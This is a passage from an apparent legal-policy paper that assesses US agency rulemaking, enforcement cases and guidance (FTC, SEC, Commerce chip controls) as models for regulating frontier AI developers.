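In a reply in the same journal issue, *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, Pierce (2012) objects that the Interior data cover the wrong rules. Agencies issue thousands of rules a year, and most are uncontroversial. He says the ossification thesis applies to the hundred or so that the White House classes as economically significant, where firms have enough at stake to fight. His objection is reasonable, and it matters for AI because a binding safety standard for frontier developers would be far more contentious than most Interior Department rules.

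Pierce concedes that nobody had systematically studied a large sample of economically significant rules, and that most existing studies covered only one or a few. Researchers tend to write case studies about rulemakings that went badly. Walters (2022), in *Reassessing the Mythology of Magnuson-Moss*, cites two averages that partly fill this gap. The Government Accountability Office found an average of about four years for a group of major rules from 2006 to 2008, and Public Citizen found an average of 2.4 years for economically significant rules over two decades. Both are much longer than the typical Interior rule took, but shorter than the five to ten years Pierce once feared.

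Pierce's second objection is that the Interior study leaves out the time before an agency publishes a proposal. In that time the agency has to draft something that can survive in court, and judges may reject a final rule that the proposal did not foreshadow. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution and found that the agency spent an average of four years before the proposal and one and a half years after it. Pierce applies the same ratio to the Interior Department and concludes that a rule with a two-year public phase took more than seven years in all. That step is hard to accept, since toxic emission standards require much more engineering work than rules on hunting or grazing. But he is right that the Interior data omit the time between a known problem and a proposal.

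He also disputes the dividing line around 1975. Courts had begun to burden agencies in the 1960s, and Supreme Court decisions in 1973 and 1978 relieved them of some trial-style hearings, so agencies were burdened both before and after that line. He would rather compare modern agencies with those before 1906, when courts rarely reviewed agency decisions. Under an 1852 law, a federal board licensed the operators of steamboat boilers and wrote safety rules with almost no required procedure. Within five years it had taken the steps that cut boiler explosions by 80%. The example shows how fast an agency can act on a visible hazard, but not how many bad rules agencies made when nobody could challenge them.

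The two sides also disagree about how long is too long. Pierce would judge delay by the deadlines Congress sets, and cites a 1985 study which found that the EPA had met only 17% of 328 deadlines in the Clean Air Act. The agency worked more slowly than Congress wanted, but procedure may not have been the reason, because Congress can set deadlines without providing the staff to meet them. Bednar (2025), who surveyed federal executives engaged in rulemaking, argues that a lack of well-managed teams with experience of both the subject and the process stops presidents from carrying out their policies. If that is right, a new AI agency with few experienced rule writers would be slow even without hard-look review.

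### The FTC as a natural comparison

The FTC allows a closer test, because the same agency has regulated business conduct under different procedures. It started issuing general consumer protection rules in 1962. The Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975 confirmed its power to do so but added new steps, and Congress added more in 1980 after businesses and legislators turned against the agency's ambitions. Lubbers (2015), in *It’s Time to Remove the “Mossified” Procedures for FTC Rulemaking*, describes the resulting process, under which the FTC had to do the following:

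1. Publish an advance notice that describes the problem, the FTC's aims and possible alternatives, invite responses, and send the notice to committees in both houses of Congress.
2. Send the proposal itself to the same committees 30 days before publishing it.
3. Publish the exact text with any alternatives, and a preliminary analysis of the costs and benefits of each.
4. Hold an oral hearing if anyone asks for one, before an independent officer, and keep a verbatim transcript.
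5. Identify disputed issues of material fact and let affected people cross-examine witnesses on them.
6. Prepare a staff report and a recommended decision by the hearing officer, and take comments on both for at least 60 days.
7. Publish a final analysis of costs and benefits, with a statement of how common the practice is, why it is unfair or deceptive, and what the rule will do to small businesses and consumers.
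8. Defend the rule in court under a "substantial evidence" test instead of the usual "arbitrary or capricious" one.

The FTC also had to keep public records of its meetings with outsiders about the rule and of certain internal communications. The FTC's own regulations required the staff report and the second round of comments, while the statute required nearly everything else.

Lubbers measured how long the FTC took under each regime, using publication dates in the *Federal Register*.

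| Group of FTC rules | Number | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier rules still in force, not subject to Magnuson-Moss procedures | 10 | 2.94 years |
| New rules under Magnuson-Moss procedures | 7 | 5.57 years |
| Amendments under Magnuson-Moss procedures | 9 | 5.26 years |
| Proposals that the FTC never finished | 6 | at least 8.66 years |
| Rules under later statutes that allowed ordinary APA procedure | 12 | 287.25 days |

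The fastest of the earlier rules, the 1964 rule on cigarette labelling and advertising, took 163 days, while the franchise rule took more than seven years. Under the later statutes the median was 190 days. The FTC finished a rule on labelling recycled oil in 64 days, and revised its telemarketing rule in 364 days despite receiving 64,000 comments. From 1980 until Lubbers wrote, the FTC started no new Magnuson-Moss rules apart from one spun off from the franchise rule, and relied on non-binding guides in most areas.

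Some of the difference between five years and 287 days comes from the way Lubbers counted. He counted Magnuson-Moss amendments from the advance notice, because the law requires that notice. He counted APA rules from the proposal, even when the FTC had chosen to publish an advance notice first. A 2002 rule on how financial companies protect customer data took 289 days by his count, but 623 days from the advance notice.

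### Whether the FTC's procedures are workable

Walters, who had worked for an FTC commissioner, argues that the Magnuson-Moss procedures are workable and that lawyers have mistaken a political retreat for a legal obstacle. He notes that many agencies acting under the APA already publish advance notices, analyse costs and alternatives, hold workshops and answer comments in detail. The main addition is the hearing with cross-examination, which the FTC can limit by deciding that no factual dispute needs resolving, setting time limits, grouping people with similar interests under one representative, or having the presiding officer ask the questions.

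He raises four objections to the averages:

- Politics changed at the same time as procedure. Three rules that the FTC started under the new procedures and finished before Reagan took office averaged 2.84 years. Three that it finished in the 1980s, under a chairman hostile to rulemaking, averaged 8.28 years.
- The later APA rules were easier. Congress had already chosen the policy and often set a deadline, so the FTC sometimes did little more than copy the statute into a regulation.
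- The FTC caused some of the delay itself. In one amendment to its mail-order rule, more than a year passed between two parties' request to address the commissioners and the session itself, a step that only the agency's own regulations required.
- The FTC also stopped using powers that had nothing to do with Magnuson-Moss. It left one grant of ordinary APA authority unused for 26 years.

The second objection is the strongest, and the table supports it. The FTC took more than three times as long to make its pre-1975 rules as its later APA rules, even though the Magnuson-Moss requirements applied to neither. An agency with a specific instruction from Congress evidently moves much faster than one that has to work out what "unfair" means in a new industry. The 287-day average is therefore a poor forecast for an AI agency with a vague mandate.

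The first objection is weaker than it looks because the FTC proposed all six rules between 1974 and 1977, so any rule it finished before 1981 had to be fairly quick. Courts also sent back most of the eyeglass advertising rule and set aside the vocational school rule, two of the three quick ones.

In 2021 the FTC removed several self-imposed steps from its rulemaking process and gave its chair control over who presides at hearings. The record since then is mixed, but two rules took less time than the old averages. The FTC issued a rule against impersonating governments and businesses in March 2024, a little over two years after its advance notice. It finished a ban on fake reviews in August 2024, after less than two years.

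The FTC's "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have required companies to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up, fared worse. The agency published an advance notice in October 2019, proposed the rule in 2023, held a hearing in early 2024 and published the final version that November. The process took just over five years, close to the average Lubbers found for amendments. In July 2025, days before companies had to comply with the main requirements, a federal appeals court struck down the entire rule.

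The court's reason was procedural. The 1980 amendments require a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits when a rule's annual effect on the economy will reach $100 million. The FTC had estimated a smaller effect and skipped the analysis. The hearing's presiding judge then concluded that the effect would exceed $100 million, but the FTC published only a final analysis. The appeals court held that companies had lost their chance to comment on costs and alternatives while the FTC could still change its mind.

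Walters had correctly pointed out that courts may not review the content of the preliminary analysis unless the FTC "failed entirely" to prepare one. The FTC lost because it had not prepared one. Its critics could fairly say that it needed only to follow the statute, but the case also shows why counting the days each step takes understates the burden of extra steps. Every additional requirement gives opponents another possible ground for overturning the rule, and an agency that discovers a mistake late may have to return to the proposal stage. The most careful agencies will respond by analysing more than the law demands, as the ossification thesis predicts.

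The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on procedure, studied the FTC's process soon after 1975. It concluded that Congress should not generally require more than notice and comment, and later recommended that agencies choose any extra procedures themselves. An AI statute could follow that advice by letting the agency hold hearings where they might be useful, such as on a disputed question about how a model behaves, without requiring them for every update to a reporting form.

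### Deadlines set by Congress

Congress can also try to speed up rulemaking by setting deadlines. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, required financial regulators to write hundreds of rules, many of them by a deadline. According to the law firm Davis Polk, by July 2013 regulators had issued final rules for fewer than two-fifths of the 279 requirements whose deadlines had passed. Some of those rules were late, so the share completed on time was even smaller.

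One of the missed deadlines was for a rule on bonuses that encourage bankers to take excessive risks. Congress gave six agencies nine months to issue the rule jointly. The agencies proposed one version in 2011 and another in 2016, and several of them proposed a third in 2024. Requiring joint action gave each agency a way to hold up the others. Proposals to divide AI oversight among several regulators could lead to similar delays.

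The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 allowed more time for a narrower rule. It requires companies in sectors such as energy and health care to report serious cyberattacks to the government within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Congress left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to define which companies and incidents the law covers, giving it two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it. The agency published its proposal slightly late, in spring 2024, then missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule and moved its target to May 2026.

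Congress made the reporting duty depend on the final rule, so companies had no obligation under the Act during those three and a half years. Even an agency that met every deadline in the timetable would have taken 42 months to require a report that companies could send in an afternoon. Because the subject was urgent and both the purpose and the reporting times were fixed, this case is a better guide than the FTC's 287-day average to how an AI incident reporting law might fare. Drafters who give an agency 180 days to write a whole set of AI rules are very optimistic.

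A deadline works better if missing it has consequences. In 1984 Congress banned the disposal of untreated hazardous waste on land, in stages, unless the EPA had set treatment standards by certain dates. This gave waste companies a strong reason to want the standards finished, and the EPA issued the last major set in May 1990, when the final stage was due to take effect. An AI statute could similarly impose a simple reporting duty from a fixed date and let the agency refine it later. Firms that wanted a more precise rule would then have reason to help the agency instead of delaying it.

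### Rules that take effect before the public comments

Agencies also have lawful ways to shorten or skip notice and comment. With a direct final rule, the agency publishes a finished rule that takes effect on a set date unless someone raises a significant objection. If someone does, the agency withdraws the rule and starts again with an ordinary proposal. This saves time on uncontested corrections, but it would not work for a contested AI standard because a single developer could stop it with one serious comment.

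An agency that issues an interim final rule, which takes effect before comments arrive, needs a legal reason for skipping the proposal. It may find "good cause", for example because an emergency leaves no time or because advance warning would let people evade the rule. An agency that has only run out of time before a deadline will often lose in court. The APA's exemption for military and foreign affairs is more secure because a qualifying agency does not have to show urgency. Congress can also exempt a particular programme by statute.

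Export controls on AI chips show how quickly an exempt agency can move. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's export controls from the APA's rulemaking requirements and most court review. In October 2022 the department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China through an interim final rule. The rule took effect in stages over two weeks, and the department accepted comments until the end of January 2023. The restrictions depended partly on how fast data could move between chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of such chips, soon offered Chinese customers versions with slower data transfer. A year later the department issued another interim final rule that dropped the data transfer test and covered those versions.

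Based on the averages for significant rules, an agency using ordinary procedure would probably not have finished the first rule by the time the department issued its revision. Notice would also have given Chinese buyers months to stockpile chips, so speed mattered a great deal for this kind of rule. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve made a similar choice in 2008, when they rescued the financial system under old statutes that had no mandatory procedures or court review. Pierce considers those powers critical to avoiding another depression.

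Skipping prior comment has drawbacks, however. Public comments can reveal errors before a rule binds anyone, and they create a record that courts and Congress can use to check the agency. Once a rule is in force, officials have less reason to reconsider it, and firms may already have spent money complying. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that agencies had asked for comments on 77 of 123 major rules issued without a prior proposal, but had not responded to the comments on 26 of those 77. Outsiders such as academics, small companies and civil society groups probably lose the most, because large firms can often speak to officials before a rule appears.

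The courts offer only limited help. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Supreme Court held that an interim final rule that invites comments can serve as the required notice for a later final rule, and it refused to examine whether the agency had kept an open mind in between. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Who Opposes the (Revised) Regulatory Accountability Act?* (2026), a bipartisan 2017 Senate bill would have set a framework for interim final rules and guaranteed at least 60 days of comment on major rules, but it did not become law.

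Negotiated rulemaking is another shortcut. It keeps the public process, but the agency brings the interested groups together to agree on a proposal before publishing it. Supporters hoped that agreement would save time and prevent lawsuits. Coglianese reports that negotiated rules took as long to develop as other rules and faced more legal challenges.

A rule that an agency issues without waiting for public comment is also easy to undo. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department extended chip controls to most of the world through an interim final rule, without asking Congress or waiting for comments. The rule also restricted exports of the weights (the learned numerical parameters) of the most advanced closed models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies had 120 days before most of the requirements applied. On 13 May,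 two days before that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

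## Making rules through enforcement cases

An agency that issues an interim final rule can postpone public comment, but it still has to write the rule. It can avoid writing one by bringing a case under an existing statute. When the agency accuses a firm of breaking the statute, it also announces how it interprets the statute, and other firms infer which practices they should stop.

The Supreme Court approved this method in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947). The managers of a utility company had bought its shares while the SEC was reviewing their plans to reorganise it. No rule prohibited the purchases, but the SEC limited the managers to their cost plus interest, and the Court upheld its decision. It reasoned that an agency may meet a problem it could not have foreseen, or may know too little about a new problem to write a firm rule. *Court Should Reexamine Chenery II* (2023) points out that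 only four justices signed the Court's opinion, and argues that due process should more strictly limit an agency's choice between writing a rule and deciding case by case. Courts have mostly left that choice to the agencies.

### From one complaint to a general standard

*The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) describes how FTC cases work. Staff investigate, usually in private, and draft a complaint and a proposed order. The company can contest the charges or sign a consent order. If it signs, the FTC publishes the documents, takes public comments for 30 days and then decides whether to make the order final. The order usually forbids the conduct in the complaint. It may also require a compliance programme, regular reports and outside assessments. More than half of the privacy orders that Solove and Hartzog reviewed had terms lasting 20 years.

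An FTC consent order is legally a contract between the agency and one company, but other companies' lawyers study it closely. Chris Wolf, who ran the privacy practice at a large law firm, told Solove and Hartzog that he read every order as soon as it came out. He took the complaint as a sign of what the FTC thought was illegal, and the order as a sign of what it thought was good practice. Another company that ignores both isn't violating the order, but it can expect the FTC to bring a case against it.

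The terms the FTC enforces in this way are very broad. In 1914 Congress considered listing the practices to forbid but decided against it. A "deceptive" act is now a material claim that is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, and the FTC need not prove that the company meant to mislead them or that anyone lost money. An "unfair" act must meet the injury test that Congress added in 1994.

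Most of these cases never come before a judge. Lubbers cites a count by Daniel Crane, a law professor, of FTC enforcement actions over 18 years. In 1,524 cases, the parties agreed to a consent decree without any adjudication. Another 475 involved some adjudication in federal court, and only 79 involved any inside the agency. These figures overstate the judges' role, because Crane counted a case as adjudicated even if a judge only set a timetable.

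### Privacy and data security

The FTC began policing online privacy in the late 1990s, when websites were starting to publish privacy policies. No general federal statute covered the data that ordinary merchants collected, but the FTC could call it deceptive when a company broke a promise in its policy. In 1998 the agency accused GeoCities, a popular host of personal web pages, of misleading users about what the site did with their information, and GeoCities settled.

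A company could avoid such a charge by promising nothing. In 2005 the FTC closed part of this gap by arguing that poor data security could be unfair even if the company had promised nothing about it. It first made this argument against BJ's Wholesale Club, a retail chain whose customers had suffered card fraud. The FTC thus extended its policy to a new problem by choosing a new kind of defendant. A rule to the same effect would probably have taken years under the Magnuson-Moss procedures.

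Solove and Hartzog argue that the FTC's settlements became the equivalent of common law, the body of law that judges build up case by case. Over time, the FTC made its standards more specific, took industry norms into account, set minimum protections that applied whatever a company had promised, and held some companies responsible for what others did. For example, a 2013 order required the phone maker HTC to adopt security measures suited to its size and the sensitivity of the data, and to have an independent professional certify that they worked.

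*FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC "Common Law" of Data Security* disputes the comparison. The FTC had reached more than 50 data security settlements, but its process differs so much from a civil trial that its standards probably differ from those courts would have developed. The critics are right about the process. In a common law case, both sides argue before a judge, who gives reasons that later judges can follow or reject. A settlement reflects what a company will accept to avoid litigation, and most of these companies faced no fine, admitted nothing and had little reason to spend money on a trial. Solove and Hartzog have good evidence that privacy lawyers treated the orders as law, but less evidence that the orders contained the right standards or that companies without access to specialist lawyers knew about them.

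### Fair notice and the Wyndham case

The hotel company Wyndham was one of the few companies to fight an FTC data security case. Hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and took payment card data from more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. According to the FTC, Wyndham's hotels stored card numbers in readable text, and one hotel used "micros" as both the user name and password for remote access to a system. The FTC sued in 2012. Wyndham argued that the FTC had no authority over cybersecurity and had never told companies what security the law required.

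In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit rejected both arguments. It held that Wyndham was entitled to fair notice of what the statute meant, but not to know with "ascertainable certainty" which security practices the FTC thought the statute required. Wyndham had allegedly lost its customers' data three times, so it should not have been surprised that a court might apply the 1994 test to it. The FTC had also published a security guide for businesses and several complaints about similar failures.

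JD Supra, a legal news site, quotes the court's remark that the consent orders "were of little use" to Wyndham in working out what the statute required, because they admitted no liability and dealt with future conduct. But the court did count the complaints towards fair notice. TeachPrivacy, a training company that Solove founded, notes that the judges set out five earlier FTC cases in a chart. The complaints are therefore a better guide to the law than the consent orders.

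The *Wyndham* ruling has mattered more since *Loper Bright*. The stricter "ascertainable certainty" test applies when an agency asks a court to defer to its reading of the law. Courts no longer defer in that way, so a firm that complains of vague wording may find it harder to win on fair notice. But *Wyndham* was an easy case, so the judges did not have to decide how much security is enough for a company that has taken some care. Wyndham settled four months later, before any court decided that question.

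### LabMD and the need for specific orders

LabMD, a small medical testing company in Georgia, had a different objection. An employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file of patients' details. The FTC filed a complaint in 2013. Its own administrative law judge ruled against it, but in 2016 the FTC ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. The order closely resembled those that dozens of other companies had accepted.

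In 2018 a federal appeals court in Atlanta set aside the FTC's data security order against LabMD. According to Justia's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the court assumed that LabMD's carelessness was unfair, but held that the order was unenforceable because it did not prohibit any specific conduct. Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Concludes FTC Data Security Order Unenforceable* quotes the court's objection that the order held LabMD to an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness". A company can face heavy penalties for breaching an order, so it has to be able to tell what would count as a breach.

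*Wyndham* and *LabMD* are compatible because a statute can require reasonable care in general terms, but an order against a named firm has to be more precise. From 2019 the FTC wrote more detailed security requirements into its orders. This made them easier to enforce and more informative for other companies, but also more likely to go out of date during a 20-year term. An AI regulator that ordered a developer to "take reasonable steps" against misuse would face the same problem of imprecision as the order in *LabMD*.

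### The SEC and crypto-assets

The SEC used enforcement on a larger scale against crypto-assets, digital tokens traded on shared electronic ledgers. Its mandate covers "securities", which include any "investment contract". In *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946), the Supreme Court defined an investment contract as an investment of money in a common enterprise with profits expected from the efforts of others. A company that sells securities must register the sale with the SEC or qualify for an exemption. Whether a token meets the test depends on how its promoters sell it, what they promise and how much buyers rely on their efforts.

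At first the SEC moved quickly. In July 2017 it published a report concluding that tokens sold by a project called The DAO were securities, but it brought no charges. That autumn, SEC staff contacted Munchee on the second day of its token sale, which was meant to finance a restaurant review app. Munchee stopped the sale and returned the money, which no rulemaking could have achieved in time.

The campaign grew under Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC from 2021 to January 2025 and oversaw more than 100 crypto cases. Gensler maintained that most tokens were securities and that the existing rules were clear. Many companies replied that the rules did not fit them. A registered exchange, for instance, may not deal directly with the public as crypto trading platforms do. In July 2022 Coinbase, the largest American platform, petitioned the SEC to write rules for digital assets. The SEC sued Coinbase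 in June 2023 for operating an unregistered exchange, two years after allowing it to go public, and rejected the petition that December.

Coinbase challenged the rejection before the same appeals court that had decided *Wyndham*. In January 2025, two and a half years after Coinbase filed its petition, the court held that the SEC had not explained itself adequately and told it to give better reasons. The court declined to order the SEC to write rules, since courts rarely override an agency's choice of procedure. Judge Stephanos Bibas, concurring, criticised the SEC for suing companies for not complying while refusing to tell them how to comply.

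Meanwhile, trial judges disagreed. In July 2023 one New York judge ruled that the payments company Ripple's token sales to institutions were securities transactions, but that its sales to the public through exchanges were not. Within weeks another judge in the same court rejected that distinction in a different case. Appeals might have produced a national answer, but the SEC's leadership changed first. The agency dropped the Coinbase case in February 2025, and by August it had given up its appeal over Ripple's public sales. Its staff issued statements identifying activities, such as some kinds of mining, that they did not regard as securities transactions.

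Congress supplied the more durable part of the answer in July 2025, when it passed the GENIUS Act. The act created a licensing system for payment stablecoins (tokens designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar) and specified that they are not securities. That month the House of Representatives also passed the broader CLARITY Act, which would divide oversight of other tokens between the SEC and the commodity markets regulator. By then, eight years after the DAO report, the SEC had stopped some frauds and many unregistered sales, but it had not settled the question its cases were supposed to answer.

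### The arguments for and against

Defenders of enforcement argue that it gives agencies better evidence than rulemaking does. An agency writing a rule has to imagine how firms will behave, while an agency bringing a case has documents, witnesses and an actual product to examine. Sharma and Rozenshtein add that investigators can obtain information that AI companies would otherwise keep as trade secrets. This is an advantage, but most of what investigators learn stays confidential, and no one tests the agency's version of events in a settlement. The evidence also comes only from the firms that officials choose to pursue, which are often the worst offenders.

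Enforcement also lets the agency make rules without forecasting future problems. The FTC, created in 1914, could regulate cybersecurity without anyone having predicted it. But officials usually wait for something to go wrong before they act. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, objects that the FTC enforces privacy only after a violation and lacks the resources to supervise its consent orders. It cites Facebook, which accepted a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had broken the order.

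Enforcement can be slower than it seems. An agency can begin a case in weeks, as happened to Munchee, but *Wyndham* took more than seven years from the first break-in to the settlement, and the FTC spent five years on LabMD before losing. An enforcement campaign produces warnings quickly, but it produces binding general law slowly, if at all. *Far From Fair, Farther From Efficient* blames the FTC's reliance on cases and guidance on its burdensome rulemaking procedures, and calls the result "whack-a-mole".

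Critics' strongest objection is that the method is retroactive, because a firm may learn what the law requires only when an agency accuses it of a violation. Defenders usually reply that the statute applied all along, and that a first FTC order mostly tells a company to change its future conduct. This reply is more convincing for Wyndham than for Coinbase, whose whole business was at stake. Retroactivity is tolerable when the firm can fix the problem cheaply, but much less so when complying with the agency's reading of the law would force it to close.

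Critics also complain about the lack of judges. The FTC's defenders can reply that any company is free to litigate and that officials pick strong cases. David Vladeck, who used to run the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told Solove and Hartzog that staff would not bring a close data security case. This is reassuring about fairness, but it weakens the claim that the cases give guidance, because companies can learn from a series of obvious failures what is clearly too little, but not how much is enough.

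Finally, an agency can drop an enforcement policy as quickly as it started one. Supporters of the SEC's reversal would call this an advantage, since the new leadership could correct what it saw as a mistake without years of procedure. Rules can be undone too, as the end of the 2025 chip controls showed, but an agency that repeals a rule must normally take comments and give reasons that a court can review. Courts seldom examine a decision to abandon a case, and neither the firms that spent money on complying nor the people the policy was meant to protect get an explanation.

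### What an agency can win

Enforcement works as rulemaking only if firms fear losing, and recent rulings have reduced what some agencies can win. For decades the FTC recovered money for consumers by going straight to federal court under its power to seek a "permanent injunction." In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held unanimously that such an injunction can stop a practice but does not include repayment. The case involved a payday lender whom a court had ordered to pay $1.27 billion.

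The FTC could still seek compensation under section 19 of its statute. If a company breaks an FTC rule, the agency can sue directly. If there is no rule, it must first win an order through its own internal process, then go to court and prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. *AMG* therefore made rules more valuable to the FTC.

The Supreme Court then limited the internal process in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The SEC had fined a hedge fund manager for fraud in a proceeding before one of its own administrative judges. The Court held that the Seventh Amendment entitled him to a jury trial because the SEC was seeking a penalty for something close to common law fraud.

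In March 2026 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, extended this reasoning to the FTC in *Intuit, Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The FTC had ordered Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, to stop advertising products as "free" when most taxpayers did not qualify. Judge Edith Jones held that deceptive advertising claims resemble the old actions for fraud and deceit, so a federal court must decide them, even though the FTC had imposed no fine. Cooley's *Fifth Circuit Holds FTC Adjudication of Deceptive Advertising Claims Is Unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the ruling largely removes the first step of the section 19 route for such claims.

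The government did not appeal. In a letter to Congress, the Department of Justice (2026) noted that the decision covers only deceptive advertising and leaves the FTC free to bring the same claims in federal court. In practice the decision reaches further, because a company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business. Nearly every national firm could therefore take a deceptive advertising order to the Fifth Circuit in New Orleans.

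Three months after *Intuit*, the Supreme Court showed how an agency could still issue fines. In 2024 the FCC fined the main mobile carriers, including about $57 million for AT&T, following press reports in 2018 about the sale of phone users' location data. The carriers relied on *Jarkesy* to challenge the fines. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) reports that the Court ruled against them 8–1 because an FCC fine is not binding by itself. A carrier can refuse to pay, without interest or further penalty, until the Justice Department sues and proves the case from scratch to a jury.

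Congress could copy the FCC's design when it creates an AI regulator, or let firms choose between the agency and a court. But the FCC's design makes the agency depend on Justice Department lawyers, who may have other priorities. Carriers that once paid to stay on good terms with their regulator may now wait to see whether anyone sues, and a well-funded AI developer could do the same.

### Claims about AI and the Rytr order

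In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases as Operation AI Comply. Some were ordinary deception cases involving a new product. DoNotPay, for example, had advertised an AI service as a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed like a human lawyer, and agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC needed no AI statute, AI rule or new legal theory to bring this case.

The case against Rytr was more ambitious. Rytr sold an AI writing tool with an option to generate customer reviews. The FTC said the tool added specific details that users had not supplied, and that some subscribers had generated thousands of reviews. It argued that Rytr had given others the means to deceive and that offering the service was unfair, but it did not accuse Rytr of posting fake reviews itself. Rytr agreed, without admitting liability, to stop selling any AI service dedicated to reviews or testimonials.

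The order lasted about a year. The Trump administration told the FTC to review existing orders and seek to undo any that unduly burdened AI innovation. Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented from the complaint, was by then the FTC's chair. In December 2025 the FTC set the order aside. Alston & Bird's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards* reports the FTC's reasoning that the original complaint did not meet the legal tests and that a tool with lawful uses is not illegal merely because someone might misuse it. Rytr consented, so nobody had cause to defend the order in court.

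Ferguson's legal objection has some force, because a company could use a review generator to draft honest reviews. But a different majority had read the same 2024 complaint under the same statute and reached the opposite conclusion, and any company that had redesigned a product in response to the order had done so for nothing. Under Ferguson the FTC continued to bring cases on the simpler theory that false claims about AI are deceptive. One was against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when, according to the FTC, tests showed 53%. The FTC has also proposed a policy statement on AI, a form of guidance it can issue without bringing a case.

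### Harm that has not happened yet

For frontier AI, the hardest question about enforcement is whether an agency can use it before a disaster. Section 5 does not require an actual injury, since a practice can be unfair if it "is likely to cause" substantial injury. The Third Circuit noted in *Wyndham* that conduct can be unfair before anyone is hurt. Sharma and Rozenshtein count the ability to act before harm occurs among the advantages of agencies, since a private plaintiff has to show a concrete injury to sue.

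The word "likely" is the difficulty. In *LabMD* the FTC had no proof that anyone had misused the exposed file. According to Paul Hastings' *11th Circuit to FTC*, the commissioners decided that a practice can be unfair if the potential injury is large, even if its probability is low. That reading would suit advanced AI, because the worst outcomes may be improbable in any one release. But when the appeals court suspended the FTC's order in 2016, pending its final ruling, it doubted that "likely" could cover improbable harm. The court never settled the point, because it later decided the case on the wording of the order. After Rytr, the FTC itself is reluctant to act on potential misuse.

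A case about catastrophic risk would therefore need evidence, before any harm occurred, that harm was probable. An agency might have that evidence if a developer's own tests had shown a dangerous flaw and the developer had released the model anyway. The agency would seldom have such evidence for a danger that nobody had yet measured. A licensing law, or a rule that requires testing before release, does not depend on proving that any particular model is likely to cause harm.

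Deception may offer an easier route, because the FTC does not have to show any injury. Several leading developers publish policies describing the tests and safeguards they will apply to their most capable models. If a developer falsely told customers that it followed such a policy, and the claim mattered to them, the FTC could treat the claim much as it treated broken privacy promises in the 1990s. As with privacy promises, a developer could avoid such cases by promising less, unless a statute required it to publish a policy and set minimum requirements for its contents.

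## Guidance that is not formally binding

Firms complain that they learn what a statute means only when an agency accuses someone of breaking it. Through guidance, an agency can explain earlier how it reads the statute or plans to use its powers, without bringing a case or seeking public comment. Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* cites estimates that an agency's guidance can run to 20, 40 or even 200 times as many pages as its regulations.

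### When guidance is really a rule

The APA exempts two kinds of guidance from notice and comment. An interpretive rule explains what the agency thinks a statute or an existing rule means. A policy statement tells the public how the agency intends to use its discretion, for example which violations it will pursue first. Bank regulators also issue supervisory letters, but these are not a separate legal category, and one letter can contain both interpretation and policy. The Federal Reserve addresses its letters to the head of supervision at each regional Reserve Bank, who passes them on to the banks.

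A policy statement must leave the agency free to decide each case on its merits. The law on interpretive rules is less settled. Parrillo notes that most of the relevant court decisions let an agency apply an interpretation as rigidly as a legislative rule, on the theory that the interpretation's content comes from the underlying statute or rule.

If a court decides that a document is a legislative rule in disguise, it can set the document aside because the agency skipped notice and comment. Raso (2010), in *Strategic or Sincere?*, describes the tests. For interpretive rules, the federal appeals court in Washington asks four questions:

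1. Without the document, would the agency still have an adequate legal basis for what it is doing?
2. Did the agency publish the document in the Code of Federal Regulations?
3. Did the agency expressly invoke its general power to make law?
4. Does the document effectively amend an earlier legislative rule?

Answering yes to the first question and no to the others suggests that a rule is a genuine interpretation. Courts usually give the fourth question the most weight. The test comes from a 1993 case about mine owners, who had to report "diagnosed" lung disease but disagreed about what counted as a diagnosis. The mine safety agency announced that an X-ray reading above a certain level was enough, and the court accepted this as an interpretation. Raso thinks a court could have written an equally convincing opinion reaching the opposite conclusion.

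For policy statements, courts ask whether the document imposes new rights or obligations and whether it leaves the agency discretion. In 1999 the same appeals court considered an offer by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law, to inspect employers less often if they met certain conditions, some of which OSHA had no power to impose directly. The court held that the benefit was so large that employers effectively had no choice. An AI agency that offered lighter oversight to developers who adopted extra safety measures could lose in court for the same reason.

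An agency can revise guidance as easily as it can issue it. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an agency may reverse its interpretation without notice and comment. But since *Loper Bright*, judges have given an agency's reading of a statute only as much weight as its reasoning deserves.

### Why firms follow guidance anyway

Critics say that agencies treat guidance as binding and pressure firms to do the same, which lets agencies avoid the APA's rulemaking procedures. Most guidance never reaches a court, and when it does, judges look mainly at its wording, such as whether the agency wrote "shall" or "may". Parrillo therefore interviewed 135 officials, industry representatives and members of non-profit groups across eight regulatory fields, in a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States. The Conference's contacts suggested many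 of the interviewees, so the sample is not random, and the interviews are better evidence of why firms follow guidance than of how often they do.

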